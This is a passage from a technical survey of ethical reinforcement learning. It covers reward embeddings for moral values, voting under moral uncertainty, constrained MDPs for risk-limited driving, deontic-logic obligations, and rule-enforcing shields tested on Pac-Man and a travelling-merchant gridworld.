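The designer also needs a complete model of the environment, including the probability of every transition, and the environment must be small enough to solve. But anyone who can compute the convex hull already has the ethical-optimal policy and could install it directly in the agent. The calculation is more useful when other people train the agent, because the designer can give them an ethical environment without knowing which learning algorithm they will use.

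Those algorithms must still reach the optimum, and with the smallest weight, even a slightly suboptimal policy may be unethical. In the civility game with a weight of 0.71, the ethical policy scores about 2.294 and the regimented one 2.282. An agent that falls half a percent short of the best score may therefore leave the rubbish lying in half of its episodes. A larger weight would widen the gap, but the researchers prefer a small one to interfere as little as possible with how the agent learns its task.

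The guarantee covers only the finished policy, not the violations that the agent commits while it learns.

### Several values in order of priority

Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, extended the method to several moral values that a society has ranked. They treat success at the task as one more value, "achievement", which may never be ranked first. The ethical policy is the best one in lexicographic order. They proved that in any finite environment some set of positive weights makes this policy optimal, and they find the weights by linear programming. The later normative restraining bolts reuse this algorithm for ordered norms.

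In the example, a car's objectives are safety, comfort and achievement, in that order of priority. Hitting a pedestrian has a safety reward of −10, and driving over a bumpy square has a comfort reward of −10. The hull contains 14 policies. The best policy for achievement alone has a task return of 10 but hits pedestrians and drives over bumps, while the ethical policy avoids both and has a task return of 6. A Q-learning agent learned the ethical policy with weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety.

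Safety thus has the lowest weight although it has the highest rank. The car receives a penalty of 5.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 7.5 for hitting a bump. This does no damage on the test map, where the car can avoid both and never has to choose between safety and comfort. If roadworks later forced it to hit one or the other, the same reward would favour hitting the pedestrian. The linear programme does not prevent this because it minimises the total score of the ethical policy, which incurs no safety or comfort penalties and therefore scores 6 whatever the two weights are. The designer would have to run the algorithm again for the changed road, since the weights express the ranking only in the environment for which the algorithm computed them.

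The calculation slows sharply as the number of objectives grows. The researchers timed it on artificial grids with two to nine objectives. On grids with seven squares in each dimension, it took 49 seconds with five objectives, almost 12 minutes with six and nearly five hours with seven. Computing the hull accounted for almost all of that time. If a society changes its ranking, the designer can keep the hull and repeat only the last two steps, which take milliseconds.

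### Several agents and deep learning

When several agents are learning, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Rodríguez Soto, López Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2023) identified a class of multi-agent environments in which they can guarantee that the agents learn to behave ethically together while pursuing their own goals.

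In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) replaced the exact calculation with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks instead of tables of values. They first trained agents with an algorithm that gives the ethical reward lexicographic priority, and used the resulting policies as a reference. They then searched for the smallest sufficient weight on the ethical reward by repeatedly halving a range. In one environment, they started with the range from 0 to 10 and trained new agents with a weight of 5. These agents came close enough to the reference in ethical return, so they tried 2.5, which also worked, and then 1.25, which did not. After six training runs, they had narrowed the threshold to between 2.34 and 2.5, and they chose 2.5.

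The test used a gathering game with more than 10⁶⁴ states, far too many for the exact method. Five agents collect apples for 500 steps, and each needs 40 apples to survive. Efficient agents pick up an apple on 85% of attempts, and inefficient ones on 15%. All agents can put apples into a donation box or take them out. The ethical reward is 0.7 for donating surplus apples and −1 for taking unneeded apples from the box.

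With two efficient agents out of five, the whole group survived in 10% of episodes without an ethical reward and in all episodes with an ethical reward weight of 2.5. With four efficient agents, a weight of about 1.72 raised the group's survival rate from 66% to 98%. These results came from a different learning algorithm than the one used to find the weights, which supports the idea of giving the environment to others to use.

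In the group with four efficient agents, the single inefficient agent had a task return of −18.1, compared with −7.9 under the reference policy, a loss that is not visible in the survival rate. The efficient agents had learned to gather faster, which left fewer apples for the inefficient one. The test for a sufficient weight sums the ethical returns of all agents, so it can miss a change of this kind.

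The approximate method needs neither a solvable model nor a learner that is certain to reach the optimum, but it no longer comes with a proof. Very large weights also have a practical drawback that the exact theory does not predict. In the gathering game, weights of 5 or more lowered the agents' task returns and added little to their ethical returns. *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments* (Mayoral-Macau, 2025) aims to use such methods for agents that operate in the real world, a far more complex setting than a grid where agents collect apples.

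### When moral theories share no scale

Some critics doubt that ethics should be expressed as a reward. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, argues that assigning numbers to outcomes naturally favours consequentialism, the view that only consequences make actions right or wrong. The normative reward partly avoids this problem because it penalises the forbidden act itself. But an agent that maximises total reward would still break a norm once to avoid breaking it twice later, which many defenders of strict duties would reject. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, think the recent turn to reinforcement learning sidelines philosophy, and they look to philosophical work on norms for clearer criteria for when an agent's behaviour counts as moral.

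*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) raises a different problem, which is how to compare rewards from different moral theories. Philosophers disagree about which theory is correct, so a designer may want an agent to weigh several in proportion to the designer's credence, or degree of belief, in each. The obvious method, multiplying each theory's reward by its credence and adding the results, requires the rewards to be in comparable units. If one theory's unit is a million times smaller than another's, its numbers are a million times larger and its reward dominates the total. A common unit may not exist, because utilitarians count harms to everyone, while many deontologists, who judge actions by rules, care more about harms that the agent itself causes.

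Ranking the theories avoids the problem, because a lexicographic comparison never weighs one scale against another. Changing the units changes the weights in the embedding but not the resulting policy. But the lower-ranked theory can then only break ties, however much is at stake according to that theory. Someone who is 60% confident in utilitarianism and 40% in deontology would probably not want that.

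Ecoffet and Lehman propose voting instead. In Nash voting, each theory becomes a separate learner inside the agent, with its own reward and an equal budget of votes to use over an episode. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. They tested this on gridworld versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent diverts it towards someone else. When the agent faced only one such decision, each theory put all its votes on the action it ranked highest, and the theory with the higher credence won even if far more was at stake for the other. The agent never chose a compromise that neither theory ranked first.

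Variance voting prevents this tactical behaviour by calculating the votes from each theory's Q-values. The agent chooses the action with the highest total

Σ Cᵢ · (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / σᵢ

Here Cᵢ is the credence in theory i, μᵢ(s) is the average of its Q-values over the actions in state s, and σᵢ is the typical spread of its Q-values around that average. Dividing by σᵢ removes the units.

In one test, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or let it hit a larger group. If the group has ten people, the utilitarian values are −1, −2 and −10, and the deontological values are −4, −1 and 0. If this were the agent's only decision and both credences were 0.5, the totals would be about −0.27, 0.49 and −0.21. The agent would divert the trolley, the second choice of both theories.

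Variance voting is also flawed, because an option that no theory favours can change the result. Suppose the agent must choose between diverting the trolley towards one person and letting it hit ten, with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. If this is again the only decision, it diverts the trolley. If a "doomsday" action is added, with a value of −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology, both theories reject it. But it greatly increases the spread of the utilitarian values, so the difference between one victim and ten counts for much less, and the agent lets the trolley hit the ten. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that the designer could delete the doomsday option here, but they do not see how to extend this fix to more complex cases.

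## Limits on expected harm: driving agents and logical obligations

The designer of an ethical environment has to compute how heavily to penalise wrongdoing. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which caps the expected total of a separate cost, the designer sets only the cap, and the training algorithm searches for the penalty weight. Two groups have applied this idea to ethics. One caps the risk that a self-driving car creates for everyone on the road, and the other replaces the numerical cap with obligations written in formal logic.

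### How training finds the price of harm

Most algorithms for CMDPs work with a quantity called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (D(π) − d)

J(π) is the policy's expected return, D(π) is its expected total cost and d is the limit. The Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, is the price per unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep λ fixed and train the policy to make L as large as possible.
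2. Measure the policy's cost and change the multiplier to max(0, λ + η · (D(π) − d)), where η is a step size.

The price therefore rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

During the first step λ · d is a constant, so the agent maximises J(π) − λ · D(π). This is the expected return for the reward R(s, a) − λ · C(s, a), which is the penalty formula with λ as the penalty weight. With λ fixed, the constrained problem is therefore ordinary reward shaping and any reinforcement learning algorithm can work on it, so the method differs from reward shaping only in its second step.

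At the delivery robot's fork, the short route earns 10 and harms someone, the long route earns 6, and the limit is 0.5 harms per delivery. Suppose λ starts at 0 and η is 0.6. The robot learns to take the short route, exceeds the limit by 0.5, and λ rises by 0.3. This repeats for 14 rounds, with harm on every delivery, until λ reaches 4.2 and the robot switches to the long route. That puts it 0.5 below the limit, so λ drops to 3.9 and the robot switches back. From then on it alternates between the routes, and harm over those later rounds averages exactly 0.5 per delivery.

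### The zero duality gap

For any multiplier λ, the largest value of L is at least as high as the return of every policy that respects the limit, because the λ term is never negative for such a policy. Each multiplier therefore gives an upper bound on the return the agent can earn within the limit. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and the best return possible within the limit. At the fork, the bound is 10 − λ/2 when λ is below 4 and 6 + λ/2 when it is above 4. The lowest bound is 8, at λ = 4, and the best permitted policy also earns 8, so the gap is zero.

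Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds for CMDPs in general. They assume that the rewards and costs are bounded, that the agent may use any policy, including random ones, and that at least one policy stays strictly inside every limit (Slater's condition). The proof relies on the fact that for any two policies there is a third whose discounted visits to each state and action are a weighted average of theirs. Its return and costs are then the same weighted average of theirs, so the achievable combinations of return and costs form a convex set.

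A limit of zero harm fails Slater's condition, because no policy can have expected harm below zero. The method still works at the fork, where any multiplier above 4 keeps the robot on the long route, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

Neural networks cannot represent every policy. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting duality gap is at most proportional to the network's approximation error, so it is small if the network is flexible enough. They add that most networks used in practice are less flexible than the result requires, since they output only the average of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. A gap can also arise when the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities exactly and wants a policy that is robust to this uncertainty, as *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong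 Duality* (2025) shows with a small counterexample.

### Why the best policy may be random

An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that makes no random choices. A CMDP often has none, as the fork shows, and this makes the optimum hard to find even when the gap is zero. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in place 1 and at least a third in place 2, and as much of the rest as possible in place 0. From place 0 it can move to place 1 or place 2, and from either of those it can stay or return to place 0. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability at every step.

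No fixed weights make this policy the only optimal one. If the multipliers for places 1 and 2 are both below 1, the agent returns to place 0 as often as it can. If one of them is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that place forever. If both are 1, every policy scores the same, so even the correct multipliers don't determine which policy the agent should follow.

Alternating updates don't settle on the best policy either. The agent swings between policies that each break a limit, and only its average behaviour over the whole run is right. If training stops at an arbitrary point, the latest policy may therefore be unacceptable. The swings get worse if the algorithm adjusts the policy only slightly between multiplier changes, which is common because full retraining takes a lot of computation. In one run, a multiplier passed the critical value after about 382,000 rounds, but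 the policy did not switch until about 390,000, and the multiplier overshot in the meantime.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by making the multiplier part of the state. The agent learns what to do at every value of the multiplier, and the updates continue after deployment. They prove that the agent then meets its limits in the long run with probability 1 and that its average reward is close to the best possible. This is a good solution for monitoring places, but it is more troubling when the limit is on harm. The multiplier records how far the agent has exceeded or undershot its allowance, so a delivery robot built this way would harm one person because it had spared the previous one.

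### Ethical risk in urban traffic

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a simulated car under such a limit, using a cost that covers everyone on the road. Their agent, EthicAR, chooses a target speed, a sideways position and a planning time of up to two seconds, and conventional controllers carry out the manoeuvre.

To compute the cost, the method predicts where other road users will be during the planned manoeuvre and how uncertain those positions are. A neural network makes the predictions for vehicles. For pedestrians and cyclists, Li and Okhrin added noise to the recorded paths, so the training cost relied on information a real car would not have. If the car's outline overlaps another road user's predicted outline, the method converts the distance between them, scaled by the uncertainty, into a collision probability.

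It then estimates how badly a collision would hurt each party, with a formula from earlier work by Geisslinger and colleagues:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − cₐ))

The constants come from empirical data, and cₐ depends on whether the collision is from the side or the rear. Δv is the speed at which the two collide, multiplied by the other party's share of their combined mass. If a car of 1,500 kg travelling at 10 metres per second hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg, Δv is about 9.5 for the pedestrian and 0.5 for the car. For a side collision, the harm scores are about 0.07 and 0.016 respectively. The formula accounts for the pedestrian's lower weight, but it has no term for the bodywork and airbags that protect the person in the car.

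A road user's risk is the collision probability times the harm, taken at the worst moment of the manoeuvre. The ethical cost adds three terms with equal weights:

- the average risk over all road users;
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users;
- the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely.

The second term is meant to spread risk fairly, but it can penalise an improvement. Suppose two people each face a risk of 0.2, and the car can lower one person's risk to 0.1 without affecting the other's. The average risk falls to 0.15, while the difference between the two risks rises from 0 to 0.1. If the worst possible harm stays the same, the sum of the terms goes up, although nobody is worse off. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality, and a designer who accepts it would want a smaller weight on the second term.

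Adding the terms also weakens one of the main advantages of a constraint, that its limit is in units of harm. Li and Okhrin tried limits of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0. Because the cost mixes risk, inequality and worst cases, none of these limits corresponds to an injury rate that the public could accept or reject.

The task reward keeps the usual driving goals. The car gains reward for staying near the desired speed and making progress, and loses reward for jerky driving. Reaching the destination adds 25, leaving the road subtracts 15, and a collision subtracts 10 if the car hits a vehicle and 15 if it hits a pedestrian or cyclist. The task reward therefore already includes a hand-set penalty for hitting people, equal to the penalty for leaving the road.

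### Results on recorded traffic

The training scenarios were 1,300 real traffic situations from the Waymo Open Dataset, recorded in six US cities, and the tests used 75 others. High costs are rare in such data. Li and Okhrin therefore used prioritised replay, in which the agent relearns more often from the experiences it predicted worst, and gave its networks a memory of recent time steps. They compared the full agent with versions that lacked one of these parts, with an agent that had the ethical cost as a plain penalty, and with one that had only the task reward. A "selfish" version limited only the risk to the car itself. With a limit of 0.6, the average risks were as follows:

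| Agent | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Ethical cost as a penalty | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Ethical limit, no memory | 0.213 | 0.046 |
| Ethical limit, no prioritised replay | 0.165 | 0.049 |
| Ethical limit, full agent | 0.071 | 0.029 |
| Selfish limit, full agent | 0.099 | 0.041 |

The full agent created less than a fifth as much risk to others as the task-only agent, and less than half as much as the penalty agent. The limit alone can't explain this advantage, because the constrained agents without memory or prioritised replay did no better than the penalty agent. The comparison also doesn't show that penalties must do worse, because a penalty agent is a constrained agent with a fixed multiplier, and a larger weight might have closed much of the gap.

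Limiting only the risk to the car itself also made it much safer for others, presumably because the same collisions endanger both sides. The ethical car was safer still for others at this limit, with a risk of 0.071 against the selfish car's 0.099, but the difference is small compared with the spread of about 0.07 in both results. As the limits tightened, the ethical car's risk to others fell from 0.099 to 0.088 and then 0.071. The selfish car's rose from 0.119 to 0.157 before falling to 0.099, so Li and Okhrin's statement that tighter limits reduced the risk to others in both modes holds at every step only for the ethical car.

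There is less evidence on driving performance. During training, all agents reached similar rewards, but only the full agent kept within a limit of 1.0. In the tests, acceleration and jerk stayed within tolerable ranges. Li and Okhrin don't report how often the cars arrived or crashed across the 75 scenarios, so it is unclear whether some of the safety came from cars failing to finish the trip.

The paper describes four situations in detail. In one, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with heavy oncoming traffic. The speed reward favours overtaking, and the other agents tried to squeeze past, while the full agent stayed behind. In another, a vehicle turns into the car's path although the car has right of way. The task-only agent and the one without prioritised replay crashed into the vehicle, while the full agent gave way. These conflicts between task and safety are mild, because giving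 way delays the car only slightly.

### Obligations in place of a number

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prefer to state the ethical requirement in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In their main example, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind, and the shortest route passes over a playground. Its obligation is roughly the following:

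The drone ought to see to it that P≥0.75(never over the playground).

The expression after "that" describes a state of affairs, here that the drone has at least a 75% chance of never entering the playground. The threshold is needed because the wind can blow the drone off course, so no policy can rule out an accident.

In their logic, Expected Act Utilitarianism, an agent "ought" to see to something if all its best actions guarantee it, where the best actions are those with the highest expected utility. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas extended this from single actions to whole policies, so that an agent's obligations are whatever its optimal policies guarantee.

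When the utility is only the task reward, this definition oddly implies that the robot at the fork "ought" to take the short route and harm someone, because that is its optimal policy. In practice, designers write down the obligation the agent should have and use the logic to test whether the reward produces it. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the more philosophical answer that the ethical obligation comes from a second, unwritten reward, and that the agent should maximise its task reward among the policies that are best by this hidden reward. They concede that this looks circular, since the only way to say which outcomes the hidden reward favours may be to state the obligation itself.

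Despite its notation, the constraint is close to that of an ordinary CMDP. The probability of entering the playground is the average, over many flights, of a cost that is 1 if the drone enters and 0 otherwise. Requiring a 75% chance of avoiding the playground therefore limits the expected cost to 0.25, and the drone may still fly over the children on a quarter of its trips. The difference is that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do not discount the probability, so an accident late in the flight counts as much as an early one.

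### Checking and repairing a policy

To check an obligation, their algorithm computes the optimal policy and deletes every action that the policy does not use. This leaves a system that has no choices and moves between states with known probabilities. A standard program called a model checker then calculates whether the required probability holds. If several policies are optimal, the algorithm checks only one, although the definition of an obligation requires all of them to guarantee the outcome. On a model of a pole balancing on a cart, with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, each published check took 21 to 25 seconds.

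The same tool can examine a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once another norm has been broken. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas gave the drone a high reward for visiting a checkpoint, which produced a duty to go there. They then forced it north, towards the playground, and confirmed that from there it was obliged to return to the start and try again.

If the optimal policy fails the check, the designer can repair it. The algorithm calculates how small changes to the policy would affect the probability of meeting the obligation and, separately, the expected utility. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compared three ways of using this information on the drone, whose best possible utility without the obligation is 142:

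- Searching between the safest policy and the reward-optimal one gave nothing better than the safest policy, with a utility of about 110.
- Following the average of the two directions of improvement raised the chance of avoiding the playground to almost 100%, with a utility slightly below 110.
- Improving safety whenever the chance was below 75%, and utility otherwise, gave a utility of almost 120 and a chance that hovered around 75%.

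They favour the alternating method because it earns the most reward while roughly meeting the threshold. But the extra 10 points come from using the whole allowance for flying over the playground. Many people would give up those points to make the agent almost certain to avoid the playground, and a designer who wants that has to set the threshold higher.

In a further test, the agent had to discover the rewards for itself in 24 random gridworlds. Coins were worth 5 points each, and the agent was obliged to have at least a 75% chance of never touching one. A shield blocked forbidden actions while the agent explored. The average chance of compliance rose towards the 75% threshold but levelled out below 70%, according to the caption of the published graph. When the agent learned only from rewards behind the shield, its chance of compliance without the shield fell below 20%. This supports the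 worry that a shield can prevent violations without teaching the agent to avoid them.

### Improving a policy within the constraint

Makarova and Abbas start from a policy that already meets the obligation and improve it one state at a time. In each state, the algorithm calculates the chance of success after each available action, discards actions whose chance is below the threshold, and picks the remaining action with the highest value. It changes the policy only if the utility improves.

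The method uses only policies without random choices. If the robot at the fork were required to have at least a 50% chance of harming no one, it would have to take the long route every time. It would then harm no one but earn 6, instead of the 8 that a coin toss allows.

Makarova and Abbas state a theorem that the algorithm's final policy meets the obligation and can't be improved by any single permitted change. The first part seems too strong for the algorithm as described, because comparing each state with the threshold doesn't protect the whole trip. Suppose a drone must have at least a 50% chance of completing its trip safely. The first leg succeeds half the time, and the second is always safe. The algorithm could replace the second leg with a more rewarding one that succeeds half the time, since 50% is enough from that point on, but the whole trip would then succeed only 25% of the time.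 Recalculating the probability from the start before accepting each change would fix this. Makarova and Abbas report no such failure in their tests, which used two environments with four and six states.

In the tests, changing one state at a time could leave the algorithm stuck at a poor policy. In the larger environment, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03, when the best permitted one was worth 78.71. Occasionally choosing a permitted action at random helped it get past such policies. On a harder obligation, to reach a goal without passing a hazard, the algorithm found the optimum in 42 of 100 runs with its best setting.

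### When the requirement cannot be met

All these methods are designed to give up task reward to meet the requirement, as long as some policy can meet it. They differ more when no policy can. Suppose the robot's long route also harms someone on six trips out of ten, and the limit is still 0.5. With alternating updates, the multiplier then rises without end. Once it passes 10, the robot always takes the long route, which is the least harmful option, and the task reward no longer affects its choice.

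Training gives a less sensible result when two limits are incompatible. Suppose both limits are 0.4 in the version of the fork where the short route harms someone and the long route trespasses. Each harmful delivery raises the multiplier on harm and lowers the one on trespass, and each trespass does the opposite. If both multipliers have the same step size, the robot eventually alternates between injuring people and crossing the field, while both multipliers keep rising. It exceeds both limits by the same amount, as though an injury and a trespass were equally bad. A designer who notices the conflict in time can avoid this by allowing no harm and unlimited trespass, which amounts to ranking the norms by hand.

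An advantage of the logical approach is that a model checker can detect an impossible threshold before deployment. The drone can avoid the playground with a probability of at most 99.8%, so a requirement of certainty would fail the check. If the designer imposed it anyway, the alternating method of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas would keep improving safety without optimizing utility, and the algorithm of Makarova and Abbas would have no compliant policy to start from. They leave conflicts between norms to future work.

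Their algorithm also behaves badly after a violation. When the agent can no longer meet the obligation, the algorithm permits every action and chooses by task reward alone. A drone that has drifted over the playground would have no incentive to leave quickly. The driving agent's training episodes end when it collides with someone, so it never learns what a driver owes to a person already lying in the road.

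## Shields that apply moral rules: Pac-Man and the bridge problem

A threshold of 75% still lets the drone fly over the playground on some trips. To rule out an action altogether, a designer can block it with a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues proposed shields in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018) to keep reinforcement learning agents out of dangerous states. Other researchers have since built shields that enforce moral rules, working mainly on two small problems. In one, Pac-Man must not eat ghosts. In the other, a delivery robot meets people on a bridge and in the water below it.

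### Computing a shield in advance

The 2018 shield is ready before the agent takes its first step. Its designer supplies a simplified model of the environment and a safety rule in linear temporal logic, a logic with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A typical rule is that the robot must never hit anyone. The calculation then works backwards from the states that break the rule:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule as unsafe.
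2. In every other state, delete each action that could lead to an unsafe state.
3. Mark any state with no actions left as unsafe, and go back to step 2 until nothing changes.

This solves the narrow footbridge problem from the delivery example. A robot that meets someone halfway across has no safe action, so step 3 marks that state as unsafe, and the next round deletes the action of stepping onto the bridge. If the robot starts in a safe state and the model includes everything that can happen, the robot always has a permitted action. This method is extremely cautious, because step 2 deletes an action however unlikely the danger is. Later shields use probabilities and delete an action only if its risk exceeds a threshold.

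Dargasz distinguishes pre-shields, which filter the actions before the agent chooses, from post-shields, which check its choice afterwards. The simplest post-shield replaces a forbidden choice with a fixed default, even when a better action is permitted. If the robot at the fork chooses the forbidden short route and the default is to wait, it waits, although it could have taken the long route. Another kind of post-shield receives the agent's actions in order of preference and carries out the highest-ranked permitted one. If the list covers every action, this gives the same result as a pre-shield.

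In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) considers temporal logic ideal for simple safety constraints but less suitable for legal and ethical norms. Such norms have exceptions, depend on definitions, and sometimes apply only because somebody has broken another norm. A person could translate these norms into temporal logic by hand, but might well make mistakes.

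### Pac-Man and the ghosts

Pac-Man moves through a maze, eats food pellets and tries to avoid the ghosts, which can eat him. When he eats a power pellet, the ghosts become scared for a while and he can eat them for extra points. Noothigattu and colleagues turned the game into a test of ethics in *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (2019) by forbidding Pac-Man to eat ghosts. The game still rewards him for eating them, so the norm conflicts with the task.

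Their agent had two policies. One sought the highest score, and the other imitated demonstrations of play that respected the ban. At each step a contextual bandit chose which policy would control Pac-Man. A contextual bandit is a simple learner that observes the current situation, picks one of a few options and receives a reward for its choice. An observer can see when control passes from one policy to the other. But Neufeld (2024) points out in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* that the method doesn't explain why either policy makes the moves it does. The method also needs enough demonstrations, and nobody has proposed a way to verify that they show ethical behaviour.

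In 2021 Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues replaced the demonstrations with written norms. Their normative supervisor is a separate program that checks each state, determines which actions the norms forbid, and lets the agent choose among the rest. On the same Pac-Man tests it did about as well as policy orchestration, though both agents still occasionally ate a ghost.

### How the supervisor reaches a verdict

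The supervisor first translates the state into facts, such as where the ghosts are and whether they are scared. It requires a labelling function that lists the facts true in each state, but no model of how the environment behaves. It then combines these facts with two kinds of norms: regulative norms, which oblige, forbid or permit something, and constitutive norms, which define one thing as counting as another.

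Neufeld illustrates both with traffic rules:

- drivers must not proceed at a red light;
- they may turn right at a red light if it is safe;
- turning right counts as proceeding;
- moving within one metre of another object counts as unsafe.

A program needs the third rule to connect the permission with the prohibition. Turning right at a red light is then forbidden in general, but the permission lifts the ban when the road is clear. If a pedestrian is standing half a metre from the car's path, the turn is unsafe and the ban applies.

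The theorem prover SPINdle draws these conclusions in defeasible deontic logic. A strict rule always holds, while a defeasible rule holds unless something overrides it. A defeater can only block a conclusion, which makes it suitable for expressing permissions. When two rules conflict, the designer can state which one takes priority. The supervisor also adds rules that limit the agent to one action at a time, so an obligation to take one action forbids all others.

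In the 2022 version, Pac-Man has a duty to be benevolent, and a chain of definitions links this duty to his moves. Moving onto a scared ghost's square counts as eating the ghost, eating the blue ghost counts as eating a person, and eating a person counts as not being benevolent. If a scared blue ghost is on the square to the east, the prover derives that moving east is forbidden. If the ghost is not scared, moving east may get Pac-Man killed but breaks no norm.

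When the prover finds that every action is forbidden, the supervisor counts the applicable rules that each action directly conflicts with and permits the actions with the lowest count. This avoids the deadlocks that a strict shield can cause, but it treats all rules as equally important.

### Turning verdicts into punishments

The original supervisor works with an agent that has already learned its task, so the agent plans without considering the norms. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car whose route crosses a private road. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance and makes it turn round, although a car that considered the ban from the start would have chosen a better route.

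In the 2022 version the supervisor therefore also takes part in training. The agent receives a punishment of −1 for each action that the prover classifies as forbidden, and 0 for any other action. It learns separate values for the game and for these punishments. One variant combines the two values in a weighted sum, while the other gives the norms lexicographic priority over the game score.

Neufeld proves that the size of the punishment does not matter, because multiplying every punishment by the same number does not change which policies incur the least punishment. This is true if the norms have lexicographic priority, but in a weighted sum the size still matters. With a punishment of −1 and a weight of 1, an agent that earns 200 points for a ghost would keep eating ghosts. The supervisor automates the decision about when to punish, but the designer of a weighted sum must still find a large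 enough weight, as in an ethical environment.

Neufeld tested the method on two versions of the game. The small one has 15 squares, 11 food pellets and a single ghost that moves at random. Pac-Man gains 500 points for winning, loses 500 for being eaten, loses 1 per step and gains 200 for eating the ghost. The larger maze has two ghosts, one blue and one orange, and the agent estimates values from a few features of the state instead of storing them in a table. Each agent played 1,000 test games. The table shows the results, with the weighted-sum version as the agent that trained with punishments:

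| Maze | Training | Supervisor in tests | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Score only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Small | Score only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Small | With punishments | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Small | With punishments | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |
| Large | Score only | No | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1.669 |
| Large | Score only | Yes | 91.1% | 1,216 | 0.043 |
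| Large | With punishments | No | 91.9% | 1,228 | 0.034 |
| Large | With punishments | Yes | 90.4% | 1,204 | 0.021 |

In the small maze, adding the supervisor to an agent that had trained only for score stopped it from eating the ghost but lowered its average score by 416 points. The missing ghost bonuses explain about 170 of these. Another 219 or so come from winning less often, since a loss scores 1,000 points less than a win. In the larger maze, the same supervisor did not reduce the share of games won, and the score fell by 330 points. If a ghost is worth 200 points there too, the missing bonuses account for almost all of that drop. Adding a shield after training can therefore remove anything from the forbidden reward alone to most of the agent's score.

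In the small maze, the agent trained with punishments but no supervisor played well but still ate 142 ghosts in 1,000 games. With the supervisor, the same agent ate one, so a permitted move must nearly always have been available. Neufeld proved that the optimal policy breaks no norms if a policy without violations exists, but the agent had evidently not learned that policy in its 9,000 training games. Punishments and the supervisor together did best in the small maze on every measure except the number of ghosts eaten.

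The version with lexicographic priority behaved exactly like the weighted sum in the small maze. In the larger maze, Pac-Man stayed on his starting square, where he could not break any norm. This was probably because estimated values are rarely exactly equal, so the game score, which was used only to break ties, almost never affected his choice of action.

Neufeld also tried an exception that allowed Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. In the larger maze, the supervised agent that had trained only for score immediately began eating blue ghosts, averaging 0.831 per game and no orange ones. The agent that trained with punishments still avoided both, although it had trained under the new rules. Its features recorded how many ghosts were nearby but not their colour, so it could not learn the distinction. After Neufeld added separate features for the two ghosts, this agent ate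 0.813 blue ghosts per game and 0.020 orange ones. Finding suitable features by hand could be impractical with more complicated norms.

### When every action breaks a norm

In the larger maze, Pac-Man can get caught between two scared ghosts and have to eat one of them. The supervisor can then only choose the lesser violation. An agent trained with punishments learns to avoid some of these traps, but if it does get caught, the punishments don't help it choose between violations, because every forbidden action gets the same punishment of −1.

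Neufeld shows the consequences with a travelling merchant, who crosses a map collecting wood and ore to sell at a market. Bandits attack him in dangerous areas, and he can fight, hand over his goods or try to escape. His norms require him to stay out of dangerous areas, but if he is attacked in one, he must negotiate, which he does by handing over his goods. The duty to negotiate is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only after he has broken the rule against entering dangerous areas.

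The map forces the merchant through one dangerous area and lets him avoid another. An agent with the 2022 punishments avoided the second area but fought the bandits in the first. Being there already broke a norm, so the agent received −1 whether it fought or unloaded, and fighting was more profitable.

The 2024 version adds violation counting. The prover counts an obligation as violated if it can derive the obligation but cannot derive that the agent fulfils it. Fighting in the dangerous area breaks two norms and unloading breaks one. The agent then chooses in three stages:

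1. It keeps the actions with the lowest expected number of violating steps from now on, with later steps discounted.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions that break the fewest norms at once.
3. Among these, it takes the one with the highest expected task return.

With this change the merchant unloaded his goods. The new definition of a violation also handles duties that the agent can fulfil in several ways. Suppose singing, like unloading, counts as negotiating. The older supervisor, which looked only for forbidden actions, could not represent this properly, because translating both definitions into obligations would have made singing and unloading each compulsory. Since the merchant can do only one thing at a time, each would also have been forbidden.

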